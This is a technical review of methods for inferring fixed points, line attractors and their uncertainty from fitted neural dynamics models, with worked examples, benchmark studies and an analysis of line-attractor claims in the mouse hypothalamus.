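If a fixed point does lie within the data, we can estimate how precisely they determine its location. Psarellis, Sapsis and Kevrekidis (2024), in *Active search for Bifurcations*, derive a formula for this. Let x* be a fixed point of the mean flow and J the Jacobian of the mean flow there. A flow drawn from the posterior differs from the mean near x* by some error e, with covariance S, so its own fixed point is at a slightly different place, x* + δ. To first order,

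0 ≈ Jδ + e, so δ ≈ −J⁻¹e.

The covariance of the location is therefore J⁻¹SJ⁻ᵀ, where J⁻ᵀ is the transpose of J⁻¹. In one dimension, this reduces to dividing the error in the flow by the slope, as with the double well earlier.

An eigenvalue close to zero makes the fixed point's location very uncertain along the corresponding eigenvector. Suppose J is diagonal with eigenvalues −1 and −0.01, and each coordinate of the flow has a standard deviation of 0.05. The location then has a standard deviation of 0.05 along the first axis and 5 along the second. A line attractor has this kind of Jacobian. The data may determine accurately where the line is, but not which states on it are true fixed points, if any are.

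A non-normal Jacobian can have the same effect without any small eigenvalue. If J has rows (−1, 5) and (0, −1), both eigenvalues are −1, yet the standard deviation of the fixed point's first coordinate is 5.1 times that of the flow.

The eigenvalues are also uncertain, because the slopes of the flow are not known exactly and the fixed point may lie somewhere else, where the slopes are different. If ΔJ is the combined error in the Jacobian, an eigenvalue changes by about ℓ·(ΔJ r), where ℓ and r are its left and right eigenvectors, scaled as before. An eigenvalue of −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 has about a 2% chance of being positive. If the standard deviation is 0.4, the chance is 31%, which is too high to call the fixed point stable with any confidence.

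These formulas assume that the flow is known fairly accurately, though Psarellis and colleagues report that they work well in practice even when it is not. The assumption is most doubtful near a line attractor, where a location error of 5 could easily put the fixed point outside the region where the linear approximation holds.

### Sampling whole flows

The location formula also assumes that every plausible flow has the fixed point. Consider f(x) = x − x³ + a, where the data determine everything except the constant a, which has mean zero. The mean flow has attractors at −1 and 1 and an unstable point at 0. If a rises above 0.385, the left attractor merges with the unstable point and both disappear. If a falls below −0.385, the right attractor and the unstable point disappear in the same way.

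| Standard deviation of a | Location error, attractors | Location error, unstable point | Flows with each attractor | Flows with all three points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 97% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 83% | 66% |

When the standard deviation of a is 0.4, a third of the plausible flows have only one fixed point. The mean flow does not show this because it has three fixed points, and the location errors do not show it because their formula uses the mean flow.

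To find such probabilities for a real model, one can draw many complete flows from the posterior and analyse each as if it were the true one:

1. Draw the inducing values from their posterior, and then draw a flow that is consistent with them.
2. Search that flow for fixed points from many starting states.
3. Compute the Jacobian and its eigenvalues at each fixed point.
4. Repeat for many flows, match up the fixed points by location, and record how often each appears and how often it is stable.

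The result is a statement such as "94% of the sampled flows have a stable fixed point in this region, and 60% have exactly three fixed points overall". A fixed point that the data do not support will appear in only some flows, or its location will vary between flows.

The first step requires drawing the velocities at different states jointly, because they are correlated and drawing each one separately would produce a jagged flow with many false zeros. Drawing the inducing values and then using only the mean flow given those values would also cause errors. With a squared-exponential kernel, every flow drawn this way would return to zero far from the inducing points, again giving a false impression of rest.

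Psarellis and colleagues sample flows to check their formulas, but they run only one search in each flow, from a single starting state. This gives a distribution for the location and eigenvalues of one fixed point. Counting fixed points requires a wider search of each flow. Hu and colleagues report P(slow), not the number of fixed points.

### Better inference with SING

All these calculations start from the posterior, so they depend on how well the fitting algorithm works. Duncker and colleagues and the 2024 gpSLDS study both estimated the hidden paths with an older algorithm that often converges slowly and can become unstable. *SING* (Hu, Smith and Linderman, 2025) replaces it with one based on natural gradients, which measure the size of a step by how much it changes the probability distribution rather than by how far it moves the parameters, as ordinary gradients do. This usually allows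 larger steps without instability.

On a linear system with Gaussian noise, SING reached the exact answer in one iteration, while the older algorithm needed several. Its calculations can run in parallel across time steps, which made it about 100 times faster than a sequential version of SING on a sequence of 4,096 steps. It is also less sensitive to the size of the time step, so a coarser time grid is often enough.

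Better estimates of the paths also led to better estimates of the flow. Hu, Smith and Linderman simulated four trials of the Duffing equation, which has attractors at (√2, 0) and (−√2, 0) and a saddle between them. All four trials started near the right-hand attractor, with noisy measurements at 30% of the time steps. SING estimated both the paths and the flow accurately in fewer than 25 rounds of training, while the older algorithm's estimates of both were still less accurate after 50.

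They fitted three kinds of flow: a GP, a neural network and a cubic polynomial. All three had similar errors, but the error measure weighted each part of the state space by the time that the true trajectories spent there. It therefore provides almost no information about the region around the left-hand attractor, which the trajectories did not cover. Only the GP had a posterior variance, and it was high in that region. The neural network also assigned a velocity to every state there, but its output did not indicate that these velocities were extrapolated. The cubic polynomial could in principle extrapolate correctly, but only because its form can represent the Duffing equation exactly.

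### What the posterior does not cover

SING is still a variational method, so it too probably understates the posterior variance. This is partly because the approximation treats the hidden paths and the flow as independent, even though the estimate of each depends on the other. In the simplest case, where two quantities are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, the best approximation that treats them as independent multiplies each variance by 1 − ρ².

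If ρ = 0.9, the reported standard deviation is 44% of the true one. A reported value of 0.05 would then correspond to a true value of 0.115, and P(slow) in the two-dimensional example would be 0.38 instead of 0.91. Better optimisation would not remove this error, because it comes from the form of the approximation.

The posterior also treats several choices as fixed. Training selects a single best value for the kernel's parameters, including the borders of the gpSLDS, and for the readout. The modeller chooses the type of kernel, the number of linear regions and the number of latent dimensions. The gpSLDS is difficult to use with more than three latent dimensions because the memory it requires grows exponentially with their number.

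Too few latent dimensions can create false fixed points in the middle of the data. Suppose the true state moves around a circle, with x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = −x₁, but the model has only one latent dimension, which corresponds to x₁. The state passes through each value of x₁ equally often in both directions, so the average velocity is zero everywhere and the fitted flow would look like a line of slow points. More data would reduce the standard deviation and raise P(slow), so the uncertainty would not show that the model has too few dimensions.

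The observation model, which specifies how the latent state generates the recordings, matters too. Most models of spikes assume that a neuron's chance of firing does not depend on when it last fired, but real neurons often fire in bursts or pause after a spike. Rosinski and colleagues added both effects to simulated spikes from 50 neurons driven by a Van der Pol oscillator. They ran SING with the standard assumption and compared it with their own method, which learns to infer the state from the recordings without modelling how the spikes arise. Their method was less affected by the bursts and pauses and better predicted the later course of the state.

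However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the observation model. Their method also had a different number of inducing points and a fixed point listed in its prior, and it performed better overall, not only when the neurons burst or paused.

Repeating a fit may not expose an erroneous fixed point. When Rosinski and colleagues fitted their model to 163 trials from 59 neurons in the mouse frontal cortex, one fixed point seemed to be erroneous, yet it appeared with every random seed. Changing the seed tests whether the optimiser reaches the same answer, but all the fits share the same data and assumptions.

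### Using the uncertainty to choose the next measurement

An experimenter who can choose where to measure can use the uncertainty about fixed points to select the most useful measurements. Psarellis and colleagues do this to search for bifurcations with as few measurements as possible. Unlike the models of neural recordings, their method measures the velocity directly, with or without noise, at any chosen state and value of a control parameter p.

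Among other bifurcations, they look for Hopf bifurcations, where a pair of complex eigenvalues crosses the imaginary axis and an oscillation typically begins. They fit a GP to the measured velocities and find the fixed point of the mean flow for each candidate value of p. They then calculate the mean and variance of the squared real part of the eigenvalue closest to the axis. For the next measurement, they choose the value of p with the lowest score, which is the mean minus a multiple of the uncertainty. A larger multiple shifts the choice from values that already look close to the bifurcation towards values about which little is known. They draw the state to measure from the distribution of the fixed point's location, add the result to the data and repeat.

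The location formula breaks down at a fold bifurcation, where two fixed points merge and disappear, because one eigenvalue of J reaches zero and J⁻¹SJ⁻ᵀ grows without limit. In one dimension, Psarellis and colleagues therefore fix the state x and find the value of p that would make it a fixed point. The standard deviation of that value is the flow's standard deviation divided by |∂f/∂p|, and this quotient usually stays finite at a fold. In higher dimensions, they likewise trace the fixed points using one of the state variables instead of p.

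They tested the method on systems with known equations. For a model of insect outbreaks, the search started from five measurements and quickly converged on the fold. It also found the Hopf bifurcation in the Brusselator, a model of an oscillating chemical reaction, which occurs at b = 1 + 1.5² = 3.25 for the setting used. Other tests included a four-dimensional model of epileptic seizures and a reaction–diffusion system reduced from 402 equations to four.

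Psarellis and colleagues also ran searches that sampled flows instead of using the formulas. Using the formulas took much less time than sampling even 20 flows, and sampling became more accurate as the number of flows increased. Early in a search, the mean flow may be too poor for the computer to find a fixed point. The method then measures the velocity where the GP's variance is highest, and repeats this until it can find a fixed point reliably.

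## Systems with known equations as tests of recovered fixed points

Researchers don't know a brain's true fixed points, so they can't check a fitted model's fixed points against them. They can, however, simulate recordings from a system whose equations they know, fit a model to those recordings, and check whether the model's fixed points match the system's. Tamura and Tanaka did this with the Chua and Dadras systems. Tests that imitate neuroscience experiments are harder because the model has to infer the state from spikes or electrical measurements. In several of these tests, models that predicted the recordings well had clearly wrong eigenvalues or rates of change, or attractors that the true system lacked.

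### Gated RNNs and neural ODEs

Sedler, Versteeg and Pandarinath (2022), in *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models*, compared two kinds of model on spikes from simulated neurons. In the main tests, chaotic systems with three variables (Lorenz, Rössler and Arneodo) drove the neurons. Each of the ten neurons fired at a rate that depended on a random weighted sum of the three variables.

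In both models, an encoder network maps a segment of spikes to an initial state, and the model runs forward from there without further input. One model uses a GRU to compute each new state. The other is a neural ODE, in which a feedforward network computes the state's rate of change and a numerical solver integrates it over time.

A model can reproduce the firing rates even when its states contain activity absent from the true system, so the team also calculated a "state R²", the share of the variance in the model's states that an affine function of the true states explains. On the Arneodo system, the GRU needed ten latent dimensions to reconstruct the activity as well as a neural ODE with three. The three-dimensional neural ODE had a state R² of 0.94, and no GRU scored above 0.69, even with 50 dimensions.

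The GRU has difficulty partly because its number of latent dimensions also limits how complex its update rule can be. With three units and no inputs, the rule has 36 weights and biases, compared with 899 in the three-dimensional neural ODE. The neural ODE also adds a change to the old state rather than computing the new state afresh. Removing either advantage from the neural ODE made reconstruction much worse, but running it in discrete time made little difference.

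The team then searched the fitted models for fixed points and plotted their eigenvalues against the true ones, but did not calculate an error score. The three-dimensional neural ODEs matched well overall. The GRUs with 10 or 25 units had many extra attracting directions, and the ten-dimensional neural ODEs tended to have extra decaying oscillations.

Neither architecture did well where data were scarce. All the models did poorly on the central fixed point of the Lorenz system, which few trajectories approached, and all of them missed one of the Rössler system's two fixed points. At the usual textbook parameter values, that point is near (5.7, −28.5, 28.5), while the second coordinate of a typical trajectory stays between about −11 and 8. Sedler and colleagues conclude that the trajectories did not determine the dynamics near such points.

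With real recordings, a modeller would have to choose the number of dimensions by how well the model predicts spikes. This would have worked for the Arneodo and Rössler systems, where predictions levelled off at three dimensions. For the Lorenz system, neural ODEs with five or ten dimensions predicted spikes substantially better than those with three, so the modeller would have chosen too many dimensions.

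### Accurate gates with inaccurate dynamics

The clearest test in the Hodgkin–Huxley study by Zang and colleagues, whose models recovered a hidden gate but not its rate of change, uses voltage clamp, in which the experimenter sets the voltage V and records the current. Each hidden gate x then follows

x' = (x∞(V) − x)/τ(V).

At a constant voltage, the gate has a stable fixed point at x∞(V) with eigenvalue −1/τ(V). A model with the right rates of change would therefore have the right fixed point and eigenvalue.

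The models inferred a latent state from 15 milliseconds of current and voltage, then used it to predict the next 20 milliseconds. Their latent variables relaxed towards voltage-dependent values, as the true gates do, so the models already had roughly the right form. After training, the team fitted a map from the latent state and voltage to the three gates, then used the chain rule to convert the model's motion into rates of change for the gates. The table gives average results for the fast gate m over five training seeds, with state and rate scored on the same samples.

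| Latent dimensions | R² for m | R² for the rate of change of m |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 0.994 | 0.303 |
| 6 | 0.994 | 0.109 |

The test works, because when the team disguised the true gates with known invertible changes of coordinates, it gave R² values of 0.995 and 0.970 for the rates. The problem occurs in more than one architecture. S4D, a sequence model that was the best predictor in the study, scored 0.993 for m and 0.406 for m's rate of change. On average, the rate estimated from S4D rose by only 0.41 for each unit increase in the true rate.

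A model can get a gate's values right for most of a recording and still get the eigenvalue wrong. Suppose the gate's time constant τ is 0.1 milliseconds, and the model has the correct fixed point but relaxes towards it at 40% of the correct speed. After a voltage step, the true gate covers 99% of the distance to the fixed point in 0.46 milliseconds, and the model's gate takes 1.15. If the voltage then stays constant for 20 milliseconds, the model's values closely match the true ones for most of that time, although its eigenvalue is wrong by a factor of 2.5.

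The rate error has two parts: state errors, which a short time constant magnifies, and the difference between the model's rates and those the true equations give at the model's estimate of the gates. Zang and colleagues show that these parts can cancel or reinforce each other, so models with similar state scores can have very different errors in their dynamics.

Testing the models on new kinds of voltage and current commands revealed problems that did not show up in ordinary held-out trials. With three latent dimensions, the average R² for the gates fell from 0.995 on familiar commands to 0.378 on new ones. With six, it was 0.841 on new commands. But the six-dimensional models also had the lowest average score for the rate of change of m, so better transfer of the gate values did not mean that the dynamics were more accurate.

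### How unrecorded neurons create false attractors

The Hodgkin–Huxley models described one complete cell. A brain recording leaves out most of the circuit, and Qian and colleagues show that this can make a fitted model contain attractors that the circuit does not have. For example, when they recorded 5% of the neurons in a feedforward chain, their fitted model looked like a line attractor. Their theory can also be used to work out a small case by hand.

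Take a chain of D neurons in which each one drives the next and all receive independent noise of equal strength:

z₁' = −z₁ + z₂ + noise  
z₂' = −z₂ + z₃ + noise  
…  
z_D' = −z_D + noise.

Every eigenvalue is −1, so no mode decays more slowly than a single neuron. Suppose we record only z₁ and fit the model x' = −x + ax + noise. Because z₂ is correlated with z₁, the fitted a includes part of the input from z₂, as if z₁ were exciting itself. With unlimited data, the best value of a is the covariance of z₁ and z₂ divided by the variance of z₁. The fitted time constant is 1/(1 − a).

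| Neurons in the chain | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted a | 0 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Fitted time constant | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 11.3 | 35.7 |

The true time constant of the recorded neuron is 1 in every column. Recording for longer would not help, because the table already assumes unlimited data. Qian and colleagues prove a similar result for any fixed number of recorded neurons at the end of the chain. As the chain grows, one eigenvalue of the fitted weight matrix approaches 1 and the others approach zero, which is the pattern of a line attractor.

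The error occurs in only one direction. If the true weight matrix is normal, the real parts of the fitted eigenvalues stay within the range of the true ones, and a symmetric circuit with a good line attractor still appears to have one when most of its neurons are missing. A fitted line attractor could therefore come from a real one or from a chain.

In a nonlinear network, the same bias can produce a qualitatively different flow. In a linear model, a fitted weight eigenvalue above 1 would make the activity grow without limit, so it would not fit the data. A saturating function such as tanh keeps the activity bounded, so such an eigenvalue can still fit the data. For example, x' = −x + a·tanh(x) has a single attractor at zero when a is 0.9, but when a is 1.1, zero is unstable and there are attractors at about ±0.55. Qian and colleagues found spurious fixed points and limit cycles in networks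 fitted to 5% or 10% of a simulated circuit. All four fitting methods produced the wrong attractor structure, and adding hidden units to represent the missing neurons did not solve the problem.

Common ways of choosing the model's size can make this worse. Modellers often pick the smallest number of latent dimensions that explains a set share of the variance. For the two integrator circuits that Qian and colleagues simulated, this rule would have given at most two dimensions, too few to represent a long chain.

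### Inputs mistaken for dynamics

A brain area also receives signals from other areas, and a modeller rarely knows what they are. Standard test systems such as Lorenz have no external input and perform no task, so they leave this problem out. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides simulated spikes from networks trained on five tasks, including the three-bit memory task, a set of 15 cognitive tasks, and control of a simulated arm. The trained networks come with the data, so users can compare the fixed points they recover directly with those of the networks. The project began as *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (2025).

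The toolkit has separate scores for underfitting, invented features and errors in inferred inputs. Input errors can lead to what its developers call dynamical misattribution. In a one-bit memory, for example, the state might stay at 1 because 1 is an attractor, or because a constant input holds it there when it would otherwise decay towards zero. If the model has to infer its inputs, both explanations can fit the same recording perfectly.

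Modellers can also make the opposite mistake of building an input's effects into the dynamics. In *JEDI*, Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026) use one network to generate a separate set of recurrent weights for each trial. They fitted this model to a network that had learned to remember a direction and report it later. The fit had an R² of 0.94, and the model's slow points closely resembled the true ones in each phase of the task, including an approximate ring of points for the remembered directions.

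This result is encouraging, but the fitted model has no input term. Inputs change the original network's fixed points while its weights stay the same, but JEDI has to represent these changes as changes in the weights. In another test, Jamkhandi and colleagues drove a simulated network with sine waves of 1 to 10 Hz. The eigenvalues of the fitted weights had larger imaginary parts at higher frequencies, which the team counts as a success. However, the simulated network's recurrent weights did not depend on the frequency, so the fitted eigenvalues partly reflect the input's frequency.

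Supplying the input can greatly improve a model's estimates of rates of change. Zang and colleagues tested an equation-discovery method with and without the experimenter's commands. With three latent dimensions, both versions recovered the gates about equally well under new protocols, with an R² of about 0.74. For the rates of change under voltage clamp, the R² was 0.63 with the commands and −0.12 without them, which is worse than always predicting the average.

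### Pushing the system during data collection

An experimenter can also choose the inputs. Tolle and colleagues study hard interventions, which set a latent variable to a chosen value, up to noise, regardless of its past. In one test, they used the FitzHugh–Nagumo equations, a two-variable model of a nerve cell that fires repeatedly. A nonlinear model trained on 200 simulated trials with random interventions recovered the limit cycle, while a linear one produced a spiral into a fixed point.

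They then varied the number of interventions in the system with two wells. The model's simulated latent paths matched the true ones little better than chance with no interventions, and nearly perfectly with about 600. Varying the strength of the pulses improved accuracy more than making their timing irregular, though both helped. Many stimulation experiments instead repeat the same pulse at regular intervals.

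In the same simulations, models with the wrong latent dynamics still produced excellent reconstructions when an encoder inferred the latent state from the whole recording. Their accuracy fell when they ran forward from the initial state alone. This rollout accuracy closely tracked the accuracy of the latent paths, which makes it a useful score to monitor.

The flow fields that Tolle and colleagues display come from whichever of ten training seeds had Jacobians closest to the true ones. An experimenter could not select a seed this way without knowing the true Jacobians. Tolle and colleagues' theory also requires distinct latent states to give distinct observations, which would fail for a long chain with one recorded neuron.

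Interventions can still expose the false time constant in the chain example if they target the right neurons. Suppose the chain has 100 neurons and we push only z₁. After three time units, 5% of the displacement remains, while the fitted model predicts 77%. If we push all 100 neurons equally, however, the upstream neurons keep driving z₁, and almost all of the displacement remains after three time units. An untargeted push would therefore seem to confirm a line attractor that does not exist. Qian and colleagues say it is not yet clear how precisely an experimenter would need to target the push.

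Tolle and colleagues also tested their method on real recordings, where they could check the predictions but not the fixed points. In one epilepsy patient, the nonlinear model's rollouts correlated at 0.71 with responses to stimulation at a site withheld from training, compared with 0.37 for the linear model. The site was only 3.5 millimetres from one used in training, so this result is weak evidence of how well the model would predict responses to stimulation at more distant sites.

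### Adding the wiring diagram

Anatomy can rule out some wrong models before any fitting. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) tested this on a simulated larval zebrafish that swims in response to moving stripes. The modelled part of its circuit has 36 units, and the team could calculate its exact Jacobian.

A language model wrote and revised the code for candidate models, and a search procedure kept developing the ones that predicted best. The best unconstrained model had almost ten times less error than standard forecasting methods, but it did much worse on a pattern of visual motion withheld from training. Its Jacobian was also wrong. In the true circuit, a group of units called the late pretectum responds to the early pretectum and has no internal connections. The model relied on connections within the late pretectum, and it oscillated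 after a push, whereas the true circuit did not.

In a second search, Lueckmann and colleagues supplied the circuit's organisation, including which connections exist but not their strengths or signs. The error in the Jacobian fell more than 30-fold, and the error in the response to a push more than fivefold. Some of this improvement came directly from the prior, which ruled out the false connections. But the model had to learn whether each real connection excites or inhibits, and it recovered these signs as well as the connections' relative strengths. The test was favourable because the team recorded every modelled unit and knew the wiring exactly.

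They also ran the true circuit's equations without the sensory input. The activity decayed to rest, and the predictions were worse than always predicting the average. Anyone who ranked models by prediction error without supplying the input would therefore have rejected the correct model.

### Eigenvalues from four training seeds

When the true equations are unknown, an easy test is to retrain the model from different random starting weights. Geenjaar, Kim and colleagues (2023) did this in *Learning low-dimensional dynamics from whole-brain data improves task capture*, using neural ODEs fitted to brain scans of about a thousand people per task. They trained an eight-dimensional model with four seeds for each of three tasks and compared the eigenvalues at the fixed points.

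The eigenvalues clustered tightly for the working-memory task. For the motor and relational-reasoning tasks, some eigenvalues fell inside the unit circle with one seed and outside it with another, so the same data gave a decaying oscillation in one model and a growing one in another. One motor model also converged poorly, and the search failed to find a fixed point in one relational model. Geenjaar and colleagues nevertheless call the eigenvalues "surprisingly robust".

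That seems too generous for the two less consistent tasks, at least on stability. When eigenvalues are near the unit circle, noisy data may not be enough to determine whether a fixed point is stable. Over 25 time steps, an eigenvalue of 0.98 shrinks a displacement to 60% of its size and one of 1.02 enlarges it to 164%, a difference that noise could easily hide. The team also ranked each model's eigenvalues by frequency before comparing them, which would make even unrelated sets look somewhat alike.

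Models trained from different seeds can agree and still be inaccurate. In the Hodgkin–Huxley study, the three-dimensional models' R² for the rate of change of m was 0.271, with a standard deviation of 0.006 across seeds, so they were consistently wrong. The working-memory result could have a similar problem. Geenjaar and colleagues suggest that its higher frequencies reflect the questions participants answered every 2.5 seconds. The questions are external inputs, but the model takes no inputs, so it would have to represent their rhythm as part of the brain's own dynamics.

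### Which checks detect which errors

These tests support several checks on a fixed point in a model of real recordings. Each check can expose a particular kind of error but miss others.

| Check | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plot the visited states around the fixed point | extrapolation, as with the distant Rössler point | false attractors in the middle of the data |
| Retrain with other seeds | features that depend on the starting weights | errors that all the fits share |
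| Run the model forward from an initial state | dynamics that a good encoder has hidden | a wrong mechanism that produces the same paths |
| Test on new stimuli or commands | shortcuts that work only on familiar inputs | wrong eigenvalues that barely affect the output |
| Simulate a rival mechanism and fit it in the same way | a method that cannot tell the two apart | mechanisms that nobody thought to simulate |
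| Push the real system and measure its recovery | false time constants and false attractors | errors in directions that the push does not reach |

Posterior uncertainty helps with the first of these, but it does not correct for unrecorded neurons or missing inputs. Simulating a rival mechanism deserves wider use because it needs no new experiment. Someone who finds a line attractor in 5% of a circuit's neurons can simulate a feedforward chain, keep 5% of its neurons, add realistic noise and run the same analysis. If the analysis also finds a line attractor in the chain, the original fit is not enough to distinguish the two mechanisms, so other evidence is needed, such as a targeted perturbation.

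## Attractors inferred from mouse brain recordings

Two claims about the mouse brain show how such checks work on real recordings. The first is that neurons in the hypothalamus store a mouse's level of aggression along a line attractor. Researchers inferred this from a fitted model in 2023 and tested it in 2024 by stimulating chosen neurons. The second is that the frontal cortex stores a planned movement by settling into one of two stable states. Each model represents a brain area, so its fixed points are hypotheses about that area. In both cases, a signal from outside the recorded neurons could also keep their activity steady.

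### A slow dimension in the hypothalamus

Stimulating a certain group of neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus makes a male mouse attack, and silencing them blocks aggression. Yet few of these neurons are active specifically during attacks. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (Nair, Karigo and colleagues, 2023) therefore examines their activity as a group. It uses recordings from mice after an unfamiliar male entered their home cage. The neurons carried a protein that glows when they are active, and a microscope on each mouse's head filmed a little over 100 of them.

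For each of six mice, the team fitted an rSLDS, which switches between several linear rules. They chose the smallest model that captured 90% of the variance. The chosen models had seven or eight latent dimensions and three or four rules. Attacks were most likely under one rule, so the team examined that rule's eigenvalues. They converted each eigenvalue λ into a time constant of |1/ln|λ|| frames. One dimension had a time constant of over 100 seconds, much longer than any other. At 15 frames per second, a time constant of 100 seconds corresponds to an eigenvalue of about 0.9993.

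Activity along this slow dimension rose as the encounter escalated. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.30 while the mouse sniffed the intruder, 0.66 during dominance mounting and 0.82 during attacks. It stayed high between attacks and decayed over tens of seconds after the intruder left. No other dimension distinguished aggressive behaviour from sniffing better than chance.

The team scored the evidence for a line attractor as the base-2 logarithm of the longest time constant divided by the next longest. In their methods section, they expect a line attractor to score above 1, but in their results they treat any score above 0 as a sign of one. The looser criterion means little, since any system whose two longest time constants differ meets it. The score also doesn't reflect how long the time constants are. Time constants of 100 and 25 seconds give a score of 2, and so do 1 and 0.25 seconds.

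In the medial preoptic area, a neighbouring region involved in mating, the same analysis gave scores close to zero. The method therefore does not find a line attractor in every recording from the hypothalamus.

The evidence for a slow dimension is stronger than the evidence for its exact time constant. Encounters between males lasted about five minutes (306 seconds) on average. If we could observe a single noise-driven mode directly for that long, and its true decay rate were 0.01 per second, the standard error of the estimated rate would be about √(2 × 0.01/306), or 0.008 per second. Estimates within one standard error would correspond to time constants from about 55 seconds to more than 500. The time constant formula also uses an absolute value, so it gives 100 seconds whether a mode decays or grows at 0.01 per second.

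### Other explanations for the slow dimension

One possibility is a feedforward chain, since the models that Qian and colleagues fitted to one also scored highly on this measure. A slow input is another. Suppose the recorded activity x forgets its past within about a second but follows an outside signal u that fades over 100 seconds:

x' = −x + u,  u' = −u/100.

After the first few seconds, x is almost equal to u, so a model without inputs would learn x' ≈ −x/100 and find a slow mode. This mode would be real but would belong to whatever produces u. In a mouse, u might reflect a lingering smell, a hormone or activity in another brain area.

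Nair and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the model two inputs, the distance between the mice and the angle at which the resident faced the intruder. Models without these inputs had similar time constants, so the inputs did not create the slow dimension. But neither input measures smell or arousal directly, and if the model is missing a slow input, we would expect the fit to produce a slow mode.

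In some recordings, the experimenters removed one intruder and introduced another 30 to 60 seconds later. Activity moved away from the line when the new intruder arrived, then soon returned to nearly the same place. This is consistent with a line attractor, but the slow-input model can behave the same way. A brief extra input would push x away from u, and x would return within seconds to u, which would have hardly changed.

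The slow time constant also varied between mice, and was longer in those that spent more of their time attacking (r² = 0.77 across 14 mice). Slower neural decay may keep a mouse aggressive for longer, or longer fights may provide longer-lasting input, which would make the fitted decay slower. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive test requires perturbing the neurons, and that they had not established whether the line attractor works without external input.

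### A second model of the same recording

Hu and colleagues reanalysed one of these mice with the gpSLDS, which gives a posterior distribution over the flow. The recording covered 104 neurons for about 343 seconds, or 5,140 time points. They treated the encounters with two successive intruders as separate trials. They kept four linear regions but used only two latent dimensions, which made the flow easier to plot.

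They then calculated the probability of slow motion at each state on an 80 by 80 grid. The states with a high probability formed a band in the same place as the rSLDS's line attractor. The original analysis could not rule out that its single fitted flow was slow there merely by chance. The new analysis addresses that objection by showing that, under the gpSLDS's assumptions, the data support slow motion along the band.

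However, both analyses used the same recording from the same mouse, so the second is not an independent replication. The posterior is also conditional on having two dimensions. A slow input or a chain squeezed into two dimensions could produce a similar band.

Hu and colleagues also tested the model's predictions in-sample, on the recordings they had used to fit it. They started simulations from states 100 time points apart and ran them for 100 to 1,500 steps. The gpSLDS, the rSLDS and a GP with a standard kernel did about equally well up to 500 steps, or 33 seconds. Beyond that, the gpSLDS did slightly worse than the standard GP but better than the rSLDS. These results measure how well each flow summarises the recording, not how well it would predict a new encounter. A mode with a time constant of 100 seconds still has 72% of its value after 33 seconds, so predicting no change might also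 do fairly well over that time.

### Stimulating five neurons at a time

If an experimenter increases x without affecting u, the increase should disappear within a few seconds under the slow-input model. On a line attractor with a time constant of 100 seconds, 82% of the increase should remain after 20 seconds.

Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. Stimulating chosen neurons with light requires holding the mouse's head still, which prevents it from fighting. However, many of the neurons that are active when a mouse fights are also active when it watches other mice fight. In freely moving mice, about 70% of the neurons that contributed to the slow dimension were the same in both situations.

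The team recorded nine head-fixed mice while they watched an aggressive mouse attack intruders, and fitted an rSLDS to each mouse's data. Every model had a slow dimension and a faster one that responded when an intruder appeared. The team then removed the other mice and stimulated five neurons at a time, choosing neurons that contributed strongly to one of the two dimensions. Each pulse lasted two seconds, with 20 seconds between pulses.

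In a simple linear system, the fitted time constants determine how activity should build up across pulses. If each pulse adds one unit of activity, a fraction r = e^(−20/τ) of it remains when the next pulse begins, along with what is left from earlier pulses. The table gives this total just before the next pulse, ignoring pulse duration. The last three rows span the range of slow time constants the team observed.

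| Time constant τ | After 1 pulse | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 50 seconds | 0.67 | 1.12 | 1.42 | 1.62 | 2.03 |
| 100 seconds | 0.82 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 2.49 | 4.52 |
| 200 seconds | 0.90 | 1.72 | 2.46 | 3.13 | 9.51 |

The results largely followed this pattern. In eight mice, stimulating the slow neurons raised activity along the line with each pulse, and activity did not return to its starting level between pulses. In seven mice, stimulating the fast neurons pushed activity away from the line, and it returned during each pause. When the team first moved the state along the line and then stimulated the fast neurons, activity returned to the new position, whereas a single attracting point would have pulled it back to the original one.

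The fast neurons are a useful control because they carried the same fluorescent protein and received the same kind of light pulses, so a slow measurement or a general after-effect of stimulation cannot easily explain the difference. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons that contributed to neither dimension did not move activity along either one.

Contrary to the linear prediction, activity stopped accumulating after the third pulse. A leaky system levels off gradually, but with a time constant of 100 seconds the fourth pulse should still have added 0.45 units. Vinograd and colleagues suggest that the line covers only a limited part of the state space. Part of the rise during a real encounter may also come from outside the brain region, since how fast activity rose along the line while a mouse watched a fight was unrelated to how strongly its slow neurons influenced one another (r² = 0.01).

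The rate of decay, by contrast, was slower in mice with stronger influences among slow neurons, with an r² of 0.87 across eight mice after the third pulse. The team measured these influences by stimulating single neurons and recording the others. In about 36% of the pairs of slow neurons, the influence was larger than that of any slow neuron on a fast one. The effect remained when the team excluded neurons within 50 micrometres of the target, which stray light might have reached.

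These results make a purely external explanation of the persistence unlikely, but they do not completely rule out a chain. Vinograd and colleagues' simulations suggest that the connections between slow neurons act over about 20 seconds. A chain of five stages, each with a time constant of 20 seconds, could hold a signal for up to about 100 seconds. Stimulating each neuron in a pair separately would help distinguish the explanations, because influence in a chain runs in only one direction.

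### Why slow chemical signals would help

Slow connections make a line attractor easier to maintain because the feedback needs less precise tuning. If the connections have a time constant τₛ and feed back a fraction g of the activity, the network's time constant is τₛ/(1 − g). To reach 100 seconds with ordinary fast synapses, whose time constant is 0.1 seconds, g must be 0.999. Reducing g by 1% would cut the network's time constant to 9 seconds, and raising it by 1% would make activity grow without limit. If the connections have a time constant of 20 seconds, g needs to be only 0.8, and reducing it by 1% lowers the network's time constant to 96 seconds.

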